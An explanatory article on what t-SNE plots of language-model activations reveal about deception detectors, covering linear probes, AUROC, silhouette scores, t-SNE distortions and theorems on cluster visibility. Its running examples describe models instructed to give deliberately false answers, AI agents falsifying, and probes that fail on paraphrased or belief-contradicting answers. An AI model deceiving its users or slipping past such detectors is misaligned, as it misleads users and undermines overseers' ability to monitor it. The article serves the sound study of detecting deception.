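# What t-SNE plots of neural activations show about a detector's discriminative power

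## Activations, detectors and the two ways of judging them

t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) is a method for drawing data with hundreds or thousands of dimensions as a scatter of points on a page. Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, introduced it and tried it on images of handwritten digits, faces and household objects. Researchers now also use it to look inside language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. Some of them build detectors, which read a model's internal numbers and estimate whether the model is inventing a fact, deceiving its user or dealing with a harmful request. Papers on such detectors often print a t-SNE plot in which the two kinds of case, say honest and deceptive answers, form separate clusters. Most also report the AUROC, a number between 0 and 1 for how well the detector ranks cases. Readers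 tend to take the plot and the number as two views of one fact. They measure different things, and the difference is easiest to see from how each comes about.

### From an answer to a score

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector h of d numbers for each token. This vector is the token's activation at that layer, and one can think of it as a point in d-dimensional space.

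*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) supplies a running example. Kumar put 1,000 factual questions to Google DeepMind's Gemma 3 models under two system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), one asking for honest answers and the other for deliberately false ones. For each of the 2,000 answers, Kumar recorded the activation at the last token, when the answer is complete. This activation has 1,152 coordinates in the smallest model and 5,376 in the largest. Each activation is labelled 0 if the answer is honest and 1 if it is deceptive, so the deceptive answers are the positive cases and the honest ones the negative cases.

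Studies differ in which tokens' activations they use. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) uses only the final token, because combining tokens made its detectors worse. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) averages the activations over the whole response. The same answer is therefore represented by a different point in each study, even before anyone draws a plot or fits a detector.

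The labels also need checking. In the method that *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) builds on, the same factual statement appears once after an honest system prompt and once after a dishonest one, and the label records which prompt preceded it. Kumar's labels also follow the prompt, and 29 to 41% of the "deceptive" answers turned out to be correct because the model had failed to lie. The detector separated these correct answers from the honest ones as well as it separated the real falsehoods. It may detect an intention to deceive, or only which prompt the model had read. In the second case the prompt is a confounder, a property that differs between the classes and can be mistaken for the property of interest. A confounder can separate clusters in a plot as easily as it can raise an AUROC, so it can mislead both ways of judging a detector.

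A detector is any rule that turns an activation into a score, where a higher score means that deception is more likely. The simplest in common use is the linear probe, whose score is a weighted sum of the coordinates:

score(h) = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + c

Alain and Bengio (2016) named such classifiers "probes" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They trained the probes separately from the network, so that measuring a layer would not change it, and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in the model. In their account, a linear probe measures how linearly separable the classes are at a layer, meaning how well a flat boundary can divide them.

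The weights come from labelled examples. Kumar used logistic regression, which converts the score into a probability and finds the weights that make the known labels most likely, with a penalty on large weights. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes a cruder method, the mass-mean probe, which subtracts the average honest activation from the average deceptive one and uses the difference as w. Both methods use the labels to choose one direction in activation space, and the probe then reduces each activation's thousands of coordinates to a single number, its position along that direction.

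When each example has more coordinates than there are examples, a linear rule can usually fit any labels, even random ones. In Kumar's study, the largest model gives each of the 1,200 training answers 5,376 coordinates. Alain and Bengio warn that measurements from a probe that overfits in this way are meaningless. The remedy is to test the detector on held-out data, which are labelled cases used neither to fit it nor to choose its settings. Kumar set aside 20% of the answers for choosing settings and another 20% for the test. At the best layer of each model, the probe reached an AUROC between 0.998 and 1.000.

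### Thresholds, rates and AUROC

To turn scores into verdicts, the detector flags every answer that scores at or above a chosen threshold. The true positive rate is the share of deceptive answers it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest answers it flags. Lowering the threshold raises each rate or leaves it unchanged.

Take three deceptive answers with scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three honest answers with scores 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Moving the threshold down through the six scores gives:

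| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve (receiver operating characteristic) plots these pairs, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. *ROC Graphs* (Fawcett, 2003) notes that medical researchers used such graphs long before they became common in machine learning. AUROC is the area under the curve. Here the curve has height 2/3 over the first third of the horizontal axis and height 1 over the rest, so the area is 2/9 + 6/9 = 8/9, or about 0.89.

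Counting pairs gives the same area. Hanley and McNeil show in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* that the area equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. The six answers form 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of one deceptive and one honest answer. The deceptive answers at 0.9 and 0.8 each outrank all three honest ones. The deceptive answer at 0.4 outranks two of them but ranks below the honest answer at 0.7. The detector therefore ranks 8 of the 9 pairs correctly, which again gives 0.89. A tied pair counts as half. A detector that guesses at random scores about 0.5, and one that ranks every pair correctly scores 1.

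AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the six values were compressed to 0.506, 0.505, 0.504, 0.503, 0.502 and 0.501 in the same order, AUROC would stay at 8/9 even though the two classes' scores would be almost equal. An AUROC also applies only to the test cases it was measured on. In Kumar's tests on the largest model, the probe that scored 1.000 on factual questions scored 0.147 on answers that contradict the model's own estimated belief, so it put most pairs in the wrong order.

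Accuracy, which Boxo and colleagues report, is the share of correct verdicts at a single threshold. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, so a detector can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at the threshold somebody wants to use. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents reached an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the positive cases when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%.

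### What the plots draw

A t-SNE plot starts from the same activations but leaves the labels out. The algorithm gives each activation a position on the page and is designed to keep activations that are close together in the original space close together on the page. The axes have no meaning of their own. The researcher colours the points by label only after every point has its position. Van der Maaten and Hinton state that class information is used to choose each point's colour or symbol but not its coordinates, and they repeat this in the user guide to their code. For Kumar's data, such a plot would show 2,000 dots, half in one colour and half in another.

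t-SNE plots are persuasive in large part because the algorithm doesn't use the labels. If the colours fall into separate clusters, the labels didn't put them there, whereas a probe is trained to find a direction that fits the labels. In this respect a clean t-SNE plot is more impressive than a clean fit on training data, and it is not foolish to be impressed by one.

But the plot also doesn't show whether a detector works on held-out cases. In a footnote, van der Maaten and Hinton defend running the algorithm several times and keeping the best map. They argue that visualisation aims to show the structure in the data at hand, not to generalise to held-out cases. That is fair for a plot, but choosing a detector by its test-set score and then reporting that score would be cheating, as the same footnote implies. The standard algorithm also gives no rule for scoring new answers, because it only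 places the points it was given.

Principal component analysis (PCA), the other common way to plot activations, finds the directions along which the data vary most and plots each point by its coordinates along the first two. It is linear, like the probe, but ignores the labels, as t-SNE does. In Kumar's results, a probe restricted to the first principal component reached an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.80, depending on the model. With the first three components it reached 0.82 to 0.96, and with ten at least 0.977. The greatest variation in these activations evidently has rather little to do with honesty, so a PCA plot could show two heavily mixed colours even when a probe using every coordinate of the activations makes almost no ranking errors.

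### Three quantities

Visual separation is how clearly the classes appear as distinct groups, with white space between them, in a two-dimensional plot. It is a property of the plot, though it also depends to some extent on the viewer.

Metric separation is how large the distances between classes are relative to the distances within them, measured in the original activation space. A common measure is the silhouette score, which Peter Rousseeuw proposed in 1987 for judging clusters. Trauwaert, Rousseeuw and Kaufman, in *Some Silhouette-Based Graphics for Clustering Interpretation*, describe it as a comparison of a cluster's tightness with its separation from other clusters. For a point i, let a(i) be its average distance to the other members of its own group, and b(i) its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Then

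s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i))

A point's silhouette value runs from −1 to 1. It is near 1 when the point is deep inside its own group and far from any other, near 0 when it is on a border, and negative when it is closer on average to another group than to its own. The silhouette score of a data set is the average over its points. Researchers can compute the score from the activations or from the coordinates of the t-SNE map, but a score computed from the coordinates describes only the map. Papers do not always make clear which was used.

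A more local measure is neighbourhood purity, the share of a point's nearest neighbours that have the same label as the point. Of these measures, it is the closest to what t-SNE is designed to preserve. Van der Maaten and Hinton tested a close variant on 6,000 handwritten digits by giving each digit the label of its nearest neighbour. The error was 5.75% in the original 784 dimensions and 5.13% on the two-dimensional map, so in that case the map preserved the purity of the neighbourhoods, or even improved it slightly.

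Discriminative power is how well a detector's scores rank positive cases above negative ones on data it was not fitted to. AUROC on held-out data measures it.

The six toy answers show how these measures can disagree. If each activation's only coordinate is its score, the deceptive answer at 0.9 lies on average 0.3 from the other deceptive answers and 0.5 from the honest ones, so its silhouette is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The deceptive answer at 0.4 lies on average 0.45 from its own group and 0.2 from the other, which gives −0.56. The average silhouette over all six points is 0.07. Neighbourhood purity, computed from each point's two nearest neighbours, is 1/3, while shuffled labels would give 0.4 on average. Both measures suggest that the classes are badly mixed, even though the AUROC is 0.89.

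In real activations the opposite mismatch can occur, where distances keep growing long after the ranking is perfect. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, trained two variants of each of five language models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong ones, and fitted probes to tell the variants' activations apart. In Gemma-2-9B the AUROC reached its maximum of 1.000 at the third layer. The Fisher separation ratio, which compares the distance between class centres with the spread within classes, kept rising with depth, to 767 at layer 42. Such large separations did not make the detectors robust. On paraphrased versions of the same questions, the AUROC of the direction Zolfaghari had identified fell to near chance.

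A reader who sees two clusters in a t-SNE plot and concludes that the detector works has therefore made at least two inferences, one from the plot to the activation space and another from the activation space to new cases. A reader who sees no clear separation and gives up on the detector has used the same inferences to reach the opposite conclusion. Which inferences from visual separation to discriminative power are sound, and under what conditions?

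## How t-SNE draws the map and what it distorts

To draw conclusions about activation space from a t-SNE plot, one has to know which features of the activations the plot preserves. It mostly does not preserve distances. The algorithm converts the distances between activations into probabilities of being neighbours, scatters the points on the page, and then moves them until the neighbour probabilities on the page resemble the original ones. Most of the known distortions come from a specific step in this process.

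People often reduce the data with PCA before running t-SNE. Van der Maaten and Hinton cut each data set to 30 dimensions to save time and suppress noise. This would probably remove little of what separates the classes in Kumar's activations, since a probe on just the first ten components ranked nearly all pairs correctly. But if two classes differ only along directions in which the activations vary little, PCA removes the difference before t-SNE begins.

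### Distances become neighbour probabilities

Write hᵢ for the activation of answer i. For every other answer j, t-SNE computes

p(j|i) = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖hᵢ − hₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

where ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖ is the distance between the two activations and the sum runs over every answer k other than i. The numerator is a Gaussian, or bell curve, with its peak at answer i. It is close to 1 for very near answers and falls quickly with distance. Dividing by the sum makes the values add up to 1, so p(j|i) is the probability of drawing j if one picked a neighbour for i at random, with a strong preference for close ones.

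The bandwidth σᵢ is the width of the bell curve, and each point has its own. The user doesn't set the bandwidths directly but chooses a single number, the perplexity:

perplexity of i = 2^H(i), with H(i) = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

H(i) is the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the other points. An even spread over 30 neighbours, with zero probability on the rest, has a perplexity of 30. Van der Maaten and Hinton therefore describe perplexity as a smooth measure of the effective number of neighbours, and give 5 to 50 as typical values. For each point, the algorithm searches for the bandwidth that produces the chosen perplexity.

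In *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, Kobak and Berens (2019) note that the perplexity is roughly the number of neighbours each point has before the probabilities fall very close to zero. With perplexity 30, each of Kumar's 2,000 answers would have a probability well above zero with only a few dozen others.

The separate bandwidths remove differences in density. For an answer with neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3 and a bandwidth of 1, the bell curve gives 0.607, 0.135 and 0.011, which become 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01 after division by their sum. An answer in a sparser region, with neighbours at 10, 20 and 30 and a bandwidth of 10, has the same exponents and therefore the same probabilities. Both sets have a perplexity of about 1.7. Because every answer must match the one perplexity set for the whole data set, the search arrives at exactly these two bandwidths, and the tenfold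 difference in spread is lost from the rest of the calculation.

In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) generated two clusters of points in a plane, one ten times as dispersed as the other. The two clusters looked about the same size in the t-SNE plots. The data were already two-dimensional, so reducing the number of dimensions cannot have caused the distortion.

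In a detector paper, t-SNE could therefore draw widely scattered deceptive answers and tightly packed honest ones as discs of equal size. A silhouette score compares the distances within classes with the distances between them, so readers cannot judge metric separation from the plot by eye. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) show in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that adding the same constant to every squared distance also leaves the map unchanged.

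Because two points usually have different bandwidths, p(j|i) and p(i|j) differ. t-SNE combines them into one affinity for the pair:

pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

where n is the number of points. The affinities of all pairs then sum to 1. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose this form because of outliers. With one common bandwidth, an answer far from all others would have almost no affinity with any of them, and its place on the map would hardly affect the fit. In the combined form every point's affinities sum to more than 1/2n, however remote the point is. An outlier therefore stays tied to whichever points happen to be nearest, and the map can understate how remote it is.

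### Where the white space comes from

The algorithm also needs affinities between positions on the page. If yᵢ is the position of answer i, they are

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

with the sum over all pairs of different points k and l. This curve is the Student-t distribution with one degree of freedom, which gives the method its "t". It falls much more slowly than a bell curve at large distances.

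Its predecessor, SNE, used a Gaussian on the page as well and suffered from what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. Doubling the radius of a ball in ten dimensions multiplies its volume by 1,024, but doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by only four. A point in a high-dimensional space can therefore have more neighbours at a moderate distance than the page can fit at that distance. If the map shows the closest neighbours accurately, it must place the moderately distant points too far out. In SNE, each of these points exerts a weak inward pull, and together these pulls draw the map in towards its centre and prevent gaps from forming between natural clusters.

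The Student-t curve relieves the crowding by letting a moderate distance in the data correspond to a much larger one on the page. One can see how much larger by asking at what map distance the Student-t curve has fallen as far as the Gaussian:

| Distance in the data, in bandwidths | Gaussian value | Map distance with the same Student-t value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 9.4 |
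| 3.7 | 0.001 | about 32 |

This comparison leaves out the global normalisation. t-SNE matches pᵢⱼ to qᵢⱼ after dividing each by a sum over many points, and those sums differ between the data and the map, so the last column doesn't predict the width of any actual gap. It does show the direction of the distortion, with close neighbours ending up slightly closer, relative to the bandwidth, and moderately distant points much farther away.

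Some of the white space in a t-SNE plot therefore comes from the method's design. This design can reveal real classes that other methods hide. On the handwritten digits, van der Maaten and Hinton found that Sammon mapping, an older method, produced a ball in which only three of the ten digits were somewhat separate from the rest, while t-SNE separated all ten almost perfectly. But the same design makes the size of the gaps hard to interpret.

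### How the points move

The algorithm compares the two sets of affinities by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution stands in for another:

C = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

The measure is asymmetric, with a larger penalty for separating true neighbours than for creating false ones. Suppose there were only two pairs of points. If both have an affinity of 0.5 in the data but 0.99 and 0.01 on the map, the map has separated a pair of neighbours, and the penalty is 1.61 (with natural logarithms). If the affinities are 0.99 and 0.01 in the data but both are 0.5 on the map, the map has placed a distant pair close together, and the penalty is only 0.64. t-SNE is therefore better at keeping neighbours together than at preserving the distances between points that are far apart.

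Kobak and Berens rewrite the cost in a form that makes the forces visible. With wᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²),

C = constant − Σ pᵢⱼ log wᵢⱼ + log Σ wᵢⱼ

The first sum's contribution falls when points with a non-zero affinity in the data move together, and the second's falls when all points move apart, whatever their affinity. Every map is therefore a compromise between attraction among a few neighbours and repulsion among all points.

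Gradient descent finds the compromise in small steps. The gradient for one point is

∂C/∂yᵢ = 4 Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ) wᵢⱼ

and each step moves the point against it, towards j if the pair is too far apart on the map (pᵢⱼ larger than qᵢⱼ) and away from j if it is too close. (The pseudocode of 2008 prints a plus sign before the gradient, where descent requires a minus.) A momentum term adds part of the previous step, which speeds up the search. Van der Maaten and Hinton ran 1,000 steps. Stopping too soon leaves its own artefacts: when Wattenberg and colleagues halted a run on two plain clusters after 10, 20, 60 and 120 steps, they got clusters that looked like lines or even single points.

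t-SNE begins with early exaggeration, which multiplies every pᵢⱼ by a constant. Van der Maaten and Hinton used a factor of 4 for the first 50 steps, and a factor of 12 for 250 steps later became the default. Since the qᵢⱼ still sum to 1, they cannot match the enlarged pᵢⱼ, and the optimisation concentrates on the largest affinities. Natural clusters become tight and widely separated, with enough empty space around them to move past one another. The factor then returns to 1, and the optimisation continues with the ordinary cost.

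Some researchers keep a smaller exaggeration factor until the end of the optimization. Kobak and Berens recommend a factor of about 4 for very large data sets, because maps of far more than 100,000 points otherwise have little white space even between well-separated clusters. They regard this as a change to the cost function, whereas early exaggeration only helps the search. UMAP, a related method that many papers use in place of t-SNE, also draws denser clusters with more white space. Kobak and Linderman (2021), in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, report that t-SNE with exaggeration produces very similar pictures. The visual separation between classes can therefore change with the exaggeration factor or the number of points, even when the classes' positions in activation space do not. A plot of a few thousand answers doesn't need exaggeration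 until the end, so papers that use it should report it.

### Distances between clusters

These steps explain why the width of a gap carries so little information. Exact t-SNE computes an affinity for every pair of points, but the usual fast versions keep affinities only between each point and its nearest neighbours, three times as many as the perplexity, and set the rest to zero. Suppose the perplexity is 30, and the honest and deceptive answers lie so far apart that the 90 nearest neighbours of every answer share its label. Then every affinity between an honest and a deceptive answer is zero, and doubling the distance between the classes would leave every pᵢⱼ unchanged. Only repulsion acts across the gap, and the gap's width depends on where the points started and when the optimisation stopped.

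Wattenberg and colleagues tested a milder case with three clusters of 50 points, two of them close together and the third five times as far away. At low perplexities, the clusters looked equally far apart. At perplexity 50, the plot gave a good sense of the true layout. At 100, the layout was still right, but one cluster wrongly looked much smaller than the others. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried gave a good result.

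The documentation of smallvis, an R package for t-SNE and related methods, repeats the experiment and adds a perplexity of 200, which restores the layout for the larger clusters. On this data set, a perplexity equal to the cluster size works. This fits the formula, because the bandwidths then have to reach beyond a point's own cluster. The rule is of little use for activations, because the number and size of the clusters are usually what the researcher hopes to learn from the plot.

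The same documentation also reports tests of what causes the false cluster sizes. Each point has its own bandwidth in the data, but the map uses one fixed curve for all points. Van der Maaten and Hinton had pointed out that, because of this mismatch, even a perfect copy of the data in an SNE map would not reproduce the data's affinities. When smallvis applied the individual bandwidths to the map in plain SNE, which uses a Gaussian curve, the three clusters came out at the right size and distance for almost any perplexity. The same change didn't help with the Student-t curve, so both the missing bandwidths and the heavy tail contribute. The fix relies on the data being two-dimensional, or nearly so, and the documentation does not claim a way to extend it to data with thousands of dimensions.

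### What changing the perplexity does

Perplexity also affects whether clusters appear. Wattenberg and colleagues plotted two well-separated clusters and found that both appeared at perplexities from 5 to 50, though with very different shapes. At a perplexity of 2, local variation dominated the plot. At 100, the clusters merged because the perplexity was no longer smaller than the number of points.

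"How to Use t-SNE Effectively" applies the method to pure noise, 500 points drawn from a single Gaussian cloud in 100 dimensions. At perplexity 2 the plot shows distinct clumps, though the data contain no clusters. With so few effective neighbours, attraction ties each point to one or two others that happen to lie nearby, and repulsion pushes these chance groups apart. At perplexity 30 the clumps are gone and the points spread almost evenly. This is a fair picture, because points from such a cloud lie close to the surface of a sphere, with similar distances between them.

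If the 500 points were coloured at random, most sizeable clumps would contain both colours, because the labels don't affect the positions. Noise at low perplexity is therefore unlikely to produce two large, cleanly coloured groups. It is a bigger problem when a researcher interprets the islands within one colour, for instance as different kinds of deception.

Shapes also change with perplexity. Wattenberg and colleagues placed two groups of 75 points around the same centre in 50 dimensions, one of them 50 times as tightly packed. At perplexity 30, the plot showed the tight group inside the loose one, but greatly enlarged. At perplexity 50, the loose group became a ring, which a reader could mistake for a one-dimensional structure. They recommend looking at plots for several perplexities. Van der Maaten and Hinton had called SNE "fairly robust" to the choice of perplexity between 5 and 50.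 The two accounts agree on the presence of well-separated clusters but differ on shape, size and distance.

### Random starts

The cost function has many local minima, so the map depends on where the points start. The original algorithm starts them in a tiny random cloud at the centre of the map, and the cloud changes with the random seed. Van der Maaten and Hinton acknowledged this as a major weakness but found that map quality, meaning how well a map fits the data, varied little between runs. Two maps can still look different when they fit about equally well.

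Kobak and Berens tested how well t-SNE preserves structure by generating 15,500 points in 50 dimensions, from fifteen types in three broad classes. Default t-SNE with a random start correctly showed ten types as isolated and five as partly overlapping. But it put the isolated types in arbitrary places that depended mostly on the random seed. The rank correlation between distances in the data and distances on the map was 0.51, compared with 0.85 for a PCA plot. The t-SNE map also preserved 23% of the relations between each type and its four nearest other types, while PCA preserved all of them.

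The t-SNE map kept only 13% of each point's ten nearest neighbours, although PCA kept almost none. This loss matters less than it sounds, because which ten points are nearest inside a round cloud is largely chance. Still, it means a t-SNE map can group points correctly while getting most of their individual neighbours wrong.

Starting t-SNE from the first two principal components, scaled down to a tiny size, improves the large-scale layout and gives the same map each time. It made no difference to the share of preserved neighbours. The start matters so much because attraction acts only between near neighbours, so later steps do not bring two related but separate islands together. *UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* (2026) gives a similar theoretical argument that UMAP's local updates cannot recover a global structure that was missing at the start.

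Kobak and Linderman ran t-SNE on 7,000 points sampled from a slightly noisy circle. With a random start it drew a knot, and with a PCA start it drew the circle. On three large collections of cell measurements, they also compared maps of random subsamples with the map of the full data. The correlation between points' positions in the two maps was 0.06 to 0.33 with random starts and 0.92 to 0.98 with PCA starts. The correlation between original distances and map distances rose only from 0.18–0.36 to 0.28–0.66, so a reproducible map can still distort the original distances.

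In a two-colour plot, the seed matters most when each class forms several islands. Deceptive answers about ten topics might form ten islands, and a random start could gather them on one side of the map or scatter them among the honest ones. Kobak and Berens saw such mixing in a standard t-SNE map of mouse brain cells, where islands of excitatory, inhibitory and non-neural cells were interspersed. In a smaller example from the documentation of openTSNE, a Python package, points of one colour appear at both the top and the bottom of the standard map, and a PCA start improves the arrangement. In such cases the classes look cleanly divided in one run and mixed in another, though a point's neighbours share its class about equally often in both.

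Readers often can't tell how a plot was initialised, because some papers give neither the software version nor the setting. *Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work* (2020) describes t-SNE as starting from random values, while *Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters in the presence of noise* (2023) reports that most implementations start from PCA. Repeating the run with several seeds is an easy but incomplete check. Wattenberg and colleagues ran t-SNE five times on points along a trefoil knot. At perplexity 2, two runs gave a closed loop and three broke it in different places, but at perplexity 50 all five looked identical. Agreement between runs shows that the optimisation is stable at that setting, but the sizes and distances in the plot can still be wrong.

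### Why the map cannot score a new answer

Unlike a linear probe, which can score any new activation, standard t-SNE has no formula for placing one on the plot. Kobak and Berens note that the method doesn't construct any mapping from the high-dimensional space to the page. The direct way to add a 2,001st answer is to rerun the algorithm on all 2,001, which may move every other point.

Kobak and Berens describe one workaround, which is to find a new cell's ten nearest neighbours among the original measurements and put the cell at the median of their map positions. To test this, they removed 100 cells from one region of a map, one at a time, and put them back. Most landed in their old clusters. They warn that the method assumes the data already contain cells of the same type, and that a new cell without a good match can end up in a misleading place. For a detector, this case matters most, because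 a new style of deception has no close match in the old data but would still get a position on the map, possibly in the middle of the honest cluster.

Placing a new answer on the map this way already involves finding its ten neighbours in activation space. The share of deceptive answers among those neighbours can serve as a detector's score, and one can compute its AUROC on held-out data without drawing a map or scoring each answer by the colours around it.

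Parametric t-SNE trains a neural network to map any activation to a point on the plot. Van der Maaten and Hinton named it as future work in 2008, and van der Maaten published a version in 2009. It supplies the formula that standard t-SNE lacks for placing new activations, but building a detector still requires adding a rule that turns positions into scores and testing that rule on held-out answers, like any other.

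The nearest-neighbour test on the digits used cross-validation, so the classifier never saw the label of the digit being tested. But that digit was already on the map and had affected its layout, whereas a detector in use has to classify activations that arrive after fitting.

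## What has been proved about clusters in t-SNE maps

The earlier theorems about t-SNE prove that well-separated clusters in the data will appear in the map, while the later ones prove how little the map determines about the data. People who read detector papers mostly need the later theorems, because they have the plot and want to learn about the activations. But the earlier theorems give a reason to trust t-SNE at all, and their conditions also matter for detectors.

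### When separated classes appear on the map

Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably*, analysed early exaggeration, the opening phase in which the algorithm multiplies every affinity pᵢⱼ by a constant α. They assume that any two points in the same cluster of m points have an affinity of at least 1/(10nm), where n is the total number of points. They also assume that the map starts inside a tiny square, as it does in practice, and that the step size h satisfies

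1/100 ≤ αh Σ pᵢⱼ ≤ 9/10

with the sum over the other points j in i's cluster. Under these conditions, the diameter of the cluster on the map shrinks exponentially until it is at most

c · h (α Σ pᵢⱼ + 1/n)

where the sum now runs over points in other clusters and c is a constant. The less affinity a cluster has with the rest of the data, the tighter it becomes.

Linderman and Steinerberger estimate that the usual settings, α = 12 and h = 200, meet the condition on αh up to about 20,000 points. These settings also fail the condition for small samples, because a point's affinities sum to about 1/n and αh therefore has to stay below about 0.9n. For the 2,000 answers in Kumar's study, that limit is about 1,800, and the usual settings give αh = 2,400. t-SNE may still work on those answers, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

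Clusters that shrink may also fail to separate, because two could shrink onto the same spot. Linderman and Steinerberger considered this extremely unlikely with a random start but did not prove that it was. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) proved it in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* by tracking the centre of each cluster. A random start places the centres slightly apart, and if the clusters have little affinity with one another, the centres barely move while each cluster contracts around its own centre.

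They call a cluster visible if any two of its points are at most half as far apart on the map as either is from any point outside it. If every cluster is visible, the map is a full visualisation. (They describe this definition as a first cut. Two parallel lines of points would fail it, though most people would see two clusters.) Their conditions concern the distances in the data. For each cluster there must be a number b such that

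- no two points in the cluster have a squared distance below b/(1 + γ), and every point has at least 51% of the cluster within a squared distance of b;
- points in different clusters have a squared distance of at least (1 + γ log n) times the larger of the two b's.

Here γ is a positive number. When γ is smaller, distances within clusters must be more uniform, but the clusters can be closer together. No cluster can be much smaller than average. A single pair of nearly identical answers is enough to break the lower limit on distances within a cluster.

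Under these conditions, with narrow bandwidths and k clusters, early exaggeration produces a full visualisation with probability at least 0.99 if α is far above k²√n log n and far below n. For two classes and 2,000 answers, α must be far above 1,360 and far below 2,000, which essentially no value satisfies. The default α of 12 is far below this range. The theorem describes behaviour as data sets become very large, and it does not apply literally to a typical detector plot. Bergam and colleagues also point to earlier work on well-clustered real data sets that do not meet the conditions and that t-SNE fails to display.

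### How far apart the classes have to be

The theorem has a more informative version for Gaussian clouds. Suppose each class is a Gaussian cloud in d dimensions with variance 1 in every direction, and the two class means are a distance Δ apart. Arora and colleagues prove that a Δ of order d^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors, is enough for a full visualisation. Squared distances average 2d within a class and 2d + Δ² between classes, and individual squared distances fluctuate by roughly √(8d). To stand out from these fluctuations, Δ² has to grow at least as fast as √d, which means Δ has to grow at least as fast as d^(1/4).

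This separation is tiny compared with the clouds themselves, which have a radius of about √d. The smallest model Kumar tested has d = 1,152 coordinates. If Δ = 10, two answers from the same class are about 48 apart and two from different classes about 49, so the silhouette score is only about 0.02. Yet a linear score along the line between the means has an AUROC of Φ(Δ/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which for Δ = 10 equals 1 to more than ten decimal places. Arora and colleagues give no constants, so we can't tell whether 10 is enough to guarantee visible clusters at this size. But as d grows, the separation their theorem requires becomes negligible relative to the distances within a class and the silhouette score falls to 0, so even the main positive theorem covers data with almost no metric separation.

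Bergam and colleagues illustrate this with two Gaussian clouds in 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 dimensions. The distances between points became more alike as the dimension increased, but the t-SNE plot stayed qualitatively the same.

The guarantee requires a separation that grows with d, but a detector does not. At Δ = 2, a linear score along the right direction has an AUROC of 0.92 in any number of dimensions. The theorem does not cover such classes, so a plot without clusters would not contradict it.

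Arora and colleagues also consider two clouds with the same centre, one between 1.5 and 10 times as wide as the other. They prove that the inner cloud becomes visible, apart from a share of errors that shrinks as d grows, but have no guarantee for the outer one. If each cloud is one class, every linear probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because along every direction the two classes have the same mean and are symmetric around it. A detector that scored each answer by its distance from the centre would be almost perfect. t-SNE can therefore show a real difference between the classes that no linear probe can use.

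### Why the groups form before the gaps

Early exaggeration closely resembles an older technique called spectral clustering. If the answers are treated as a network, pᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between answers i and j. Each step of early exaggeration moves every point part of the way towards a weighted average of the points it is linked to. Over repeated steps, positions within a strongly linked group quickly even out, but positions in weakly linked groups take much longer to converge. Cai and Ma (2022), in *Theoretical Foundations of t-SNE for Visualizing High-Dimensional Clustered Data*, prove that in the limit of large data sets these steps are equivalent to power iteration on the network's Laplacian, a matrix built from the link strengths. Spectral clustering finds groups from the eigenvectors of the same matrix.

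Linderman and Steinerberger had noticed the connection between spectral clustering and t-SNE earlier, and they warn against using one to confirm the other. If a detector paper reports that a spectral method found the same two groups as the t-SNE plot, the agreement adds little evidence, because the two methods largely perform the same analysis.

When exaggeration ends, the map enters what Cai and Ma call the amplification phase. The clusters repel one another and move apart, and the whole map can grow with every step. A stabilisation phase of local adjustments follows. The groups therefore form first, from the links in the data, and repulsion later creates much of the white space. In a run on 10,000 handwritten digits with a much larger α than usual, Linderman and Steinerberger likewise found that early exaggeration did essentially all the clustering and later steps rearranged the clusters.

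Averaging for too long during early exaggeration can create false clusters when the real ones are weak. For such data, Cai and Ma suggest stopping after about (log n)² steps, which is 57 for 2,000 answers, compared with the usual default of 250. They consider a standard map reliable for judging which points belong together, but not which clusters are neighbours. They also advise several runs, because a random start followed by repulsion occasionally splits a cluster that is whole in the data.

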